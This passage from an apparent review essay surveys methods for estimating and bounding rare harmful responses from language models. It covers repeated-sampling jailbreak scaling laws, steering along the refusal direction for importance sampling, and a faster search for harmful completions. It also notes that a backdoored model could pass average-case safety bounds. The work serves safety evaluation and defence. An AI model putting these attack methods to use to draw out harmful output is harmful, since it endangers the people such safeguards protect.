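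Biroli disputes both parts of this picture. In his data, the exponent of the supposed power law rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. He attributes the exponential decline to short test lists. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve describes only that request, and the chance that an attack on a single request has not yet succeeded always falls exponentially with the number of tries. When he used more requests, the exponential decline began later. But his attacks add random noise to the input, and he excludes attacks that refine their text step by step. So his explanation may not cover the attack text that Halder and colleagues used, which can raise the minimum failure probability.

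Biroli fitted his own five-parameter law to at most 100 noisy versions of each request and used it to predict the share remaining at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' law. These results depend on the judge. When people checked responses blind, they found that only 14% of those his main judge had flagged on one model were harmful. The law predicted about as well with a stricter judge, so the shape of the curve seems more reliable than its level.

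### The risk of a single prompt

All these forecasts need estimates of small failure probabilities, and estimating them by direct sampling is slow. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 responses, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples will contain no failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests when it always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response.

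Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to find such probabilities with fewer samples. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations along the refusal direction, and sample k responses from that version. Each response x that the judge scores as harmful (h = 1) counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p_original(x) / p_unsafe(x).

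For instance, if 200 of 500 responses are harmful and the original model was 4,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is (200/500)/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The estimates are guaranteed to be right on average over many runs, provided that the unsafe version can produce every response the original can. A single run's estimate can still be much too low if the unsafe version seldom writes the original's most likely harmful responses. The method also needs the model's weights, and it estimates how often the judge flags responses, so the judge's errors carry over into the estimates. In their comparison, Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful response. They therefore did not test the accuracy of their smallest estimates,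 some of which are far below one in a million.

They then had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ordinary ways, and found that rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. The 19% comes from the worst of the 25 rewordings, so chance may exaggerate the gap, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful responses sooner.

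A landscape can contain such a change and still have a modest Lipschitz constant. If the two wordings lie 0.05 apart, the slope between them is about 4, even though the risk grows about 200,000-fold. Smoothness in p can therefore be enough to predict common failures, but predicting rare ones would also require log p to be smooth.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to forecast the worst case for unseen prompts. If a share s of test prompts has a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts also exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers split the reworded prompts at random, so most requests probably had wordings in both halves. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests more than for new requests.

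Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, look for harmful responses without estimating their probability. Their method generates the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses to a prompt and keeps the 256 that best combine plausible text with variety. It extends these, selects again, and ends with 64 complete responses. On average over four models and four benchmarks, at least one of the 64 was harmful for 96% of prompts, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples. This nearly matched the rate for 1,024 full responses and took 8 to 29% of the time needed to generate them.

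The only theorem covers the selection step. It guarantees that each selected set scores at least half as well as the best possible set on the combined measure of plausibility and variety, but not that the set contains a harmful response if one exists. The search works because harmful responses usually differ in meaning from refusals, which Hajra and colleagues describe as an observation. A search that finds nothing therefore sets no upper limit on the probability of a harmful response, and one that finds several doesn't show how likely they were.

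### Limits in both directions

The main result of *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) is a lower limit on the probability that a model fails on a given prompt. A model's possible responses form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program searches the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. Since these are separate outcomes with known probabilities, the true failure probability is at least their total, even if the search misses many other harmful responses.

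This limit is certain, but it can show only that a model is unsafe. It applies to one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one judge, and it assumes that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. Three of the four tests used a list of forbidden words as the judge. Such a list satisfies that assumption, but it also flags a response that mentions a forbidden word in a warning.

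For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a sample. If n independent responses include no failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

In one test on Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, the probability of a harmful response had a lower limit of about 1 in 2.4 million and an upper limit of about 1 in 19. The upper limit is loose because each test generated only 1,000 tokens, which the formula implies is about 70 short responses. With 10,000 harmless responses, the upper limit would be 0.04%, and lowering it to one in a million would take 3.7 million harmless responses.

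The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate across a population of prompts if the tester draws a new random prompt each time. This holds for any landscape, including a scattered one, but only while users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Even a limit of one in a million would allow 2,500 failures a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful responses, the limit on real failures is 1.25 times as high.

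An upper limit on the failure rate in average use does little to rule out failures caused by a determined attacker. A model with a cryptographic backdoor could stay within the limit, for example, even though anyone with the key could make it fail at will. Unlike the average limit, a limit for the worst prompt depends on smoothness, because it requires a Lipschitz constant, which nobody has for a real language model.

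### The attacker's advantage

In the example with 5,000 prompts, an attacker with the same surrogate needs to find only one failure. Sampling many responses to each of the five top-ranked prompts gives the attacker a 92% chance of finding one, compared with 58% for five prompts chosen at random. The defender, who uses the surrogate to choose 500 prompts to test, still misses 600 failures.

The example somewhat overstates the attacker's gain, because most attackers want help with a particular request. They need a surrogate that ranks different wordings of that request. Forecasts can also help an attacker with a fixed budget decide whether to use many queries from a less expensive model or fewer from a better one. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to make this decision. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.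 When the options differed in risk by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Hajra and colleagues reply that their search creates no new vulnerabilities, because the harmful responses are already in the model's distribution and simpler methods can reach them. This is true, but a search that takes a tenth of the time also lets attackers find those responses faster. An attacker would need the model's internal states, which are available for open models but not for models behind a company's interface.

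Defenders also have advantages. A developer can run far more tests than most attackers, see how the model computes its responses, and share failures with other developers, which gives everyone's surrogates more training data. The developer may also have better models to attack with. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports that, across more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, more capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This favours a developer that tests its model with its strongest internal systems, at least until attackers get access to equally strong ones.

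Most importantly, defenders can change the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining cut the success rate of Best-of-N after 7,200 tries from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B, and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. Hajra and colleagues retrained a model on harmful responses that their search had found, paired with refusals. This reduced the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 64 samples from 75% to 24%. Training on failures from ordinary sampling reduced it only to 36%, which suggests that retraining works better with a varied set of failures.

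These are large improvements, but an attacker willing to make thousands of tries still succeeded on more than one request in ten. Developers of open models also can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so a later repair doesn't protect against attackers who use those copies.

### Why a repair makes the surrogate out of date

A surrogate predicts the behaviour of the model that produced its training data. Retraining changes weights that affect every prompt, so failure probabilities can change well outside the region the developers meant to repair. The surrogate will keep predicting failures in the repaired region and will miss any that the repair has created elsewhere. A Gaussian process won't report more uncertainty after retraining or any other change of model.

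Training can also change how unevenly risk is spread across requests. Biroli compared Qwen 2.5 7B before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In his fitted model, Qwen failed on a typical request about 49% of the time before this training and about 1% afterwards. Most requests fell between 35% and 67% before and between 0.2% and 7% afterwards, so the top of the range went from about twice the bottom to more than 30 times. The comparison is rough because he adjusted the strength of the attack separately for each model, but it suggests that a surrogate fitted before such training would misjudge both the average risk and how much the risk varies between requests.

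Frequency forecasts become outdated too, because a repair changes the tail they extrapolate. If the repair works, attackers will also switch to other prompts, so the mix of prompts in deployment changes along with the model.

After a repair, the feature map may still be useful, and developers can use the old surrogate's predictions as the prior mean for a new one. This assumes that the pattern of failures carries over from the old version of the model to the new one. That is more plausible than for two unrelated models, but developers still need to check it on new random prompts. The old failures are a poor check because they are the prompts the repair was most likely to fix.
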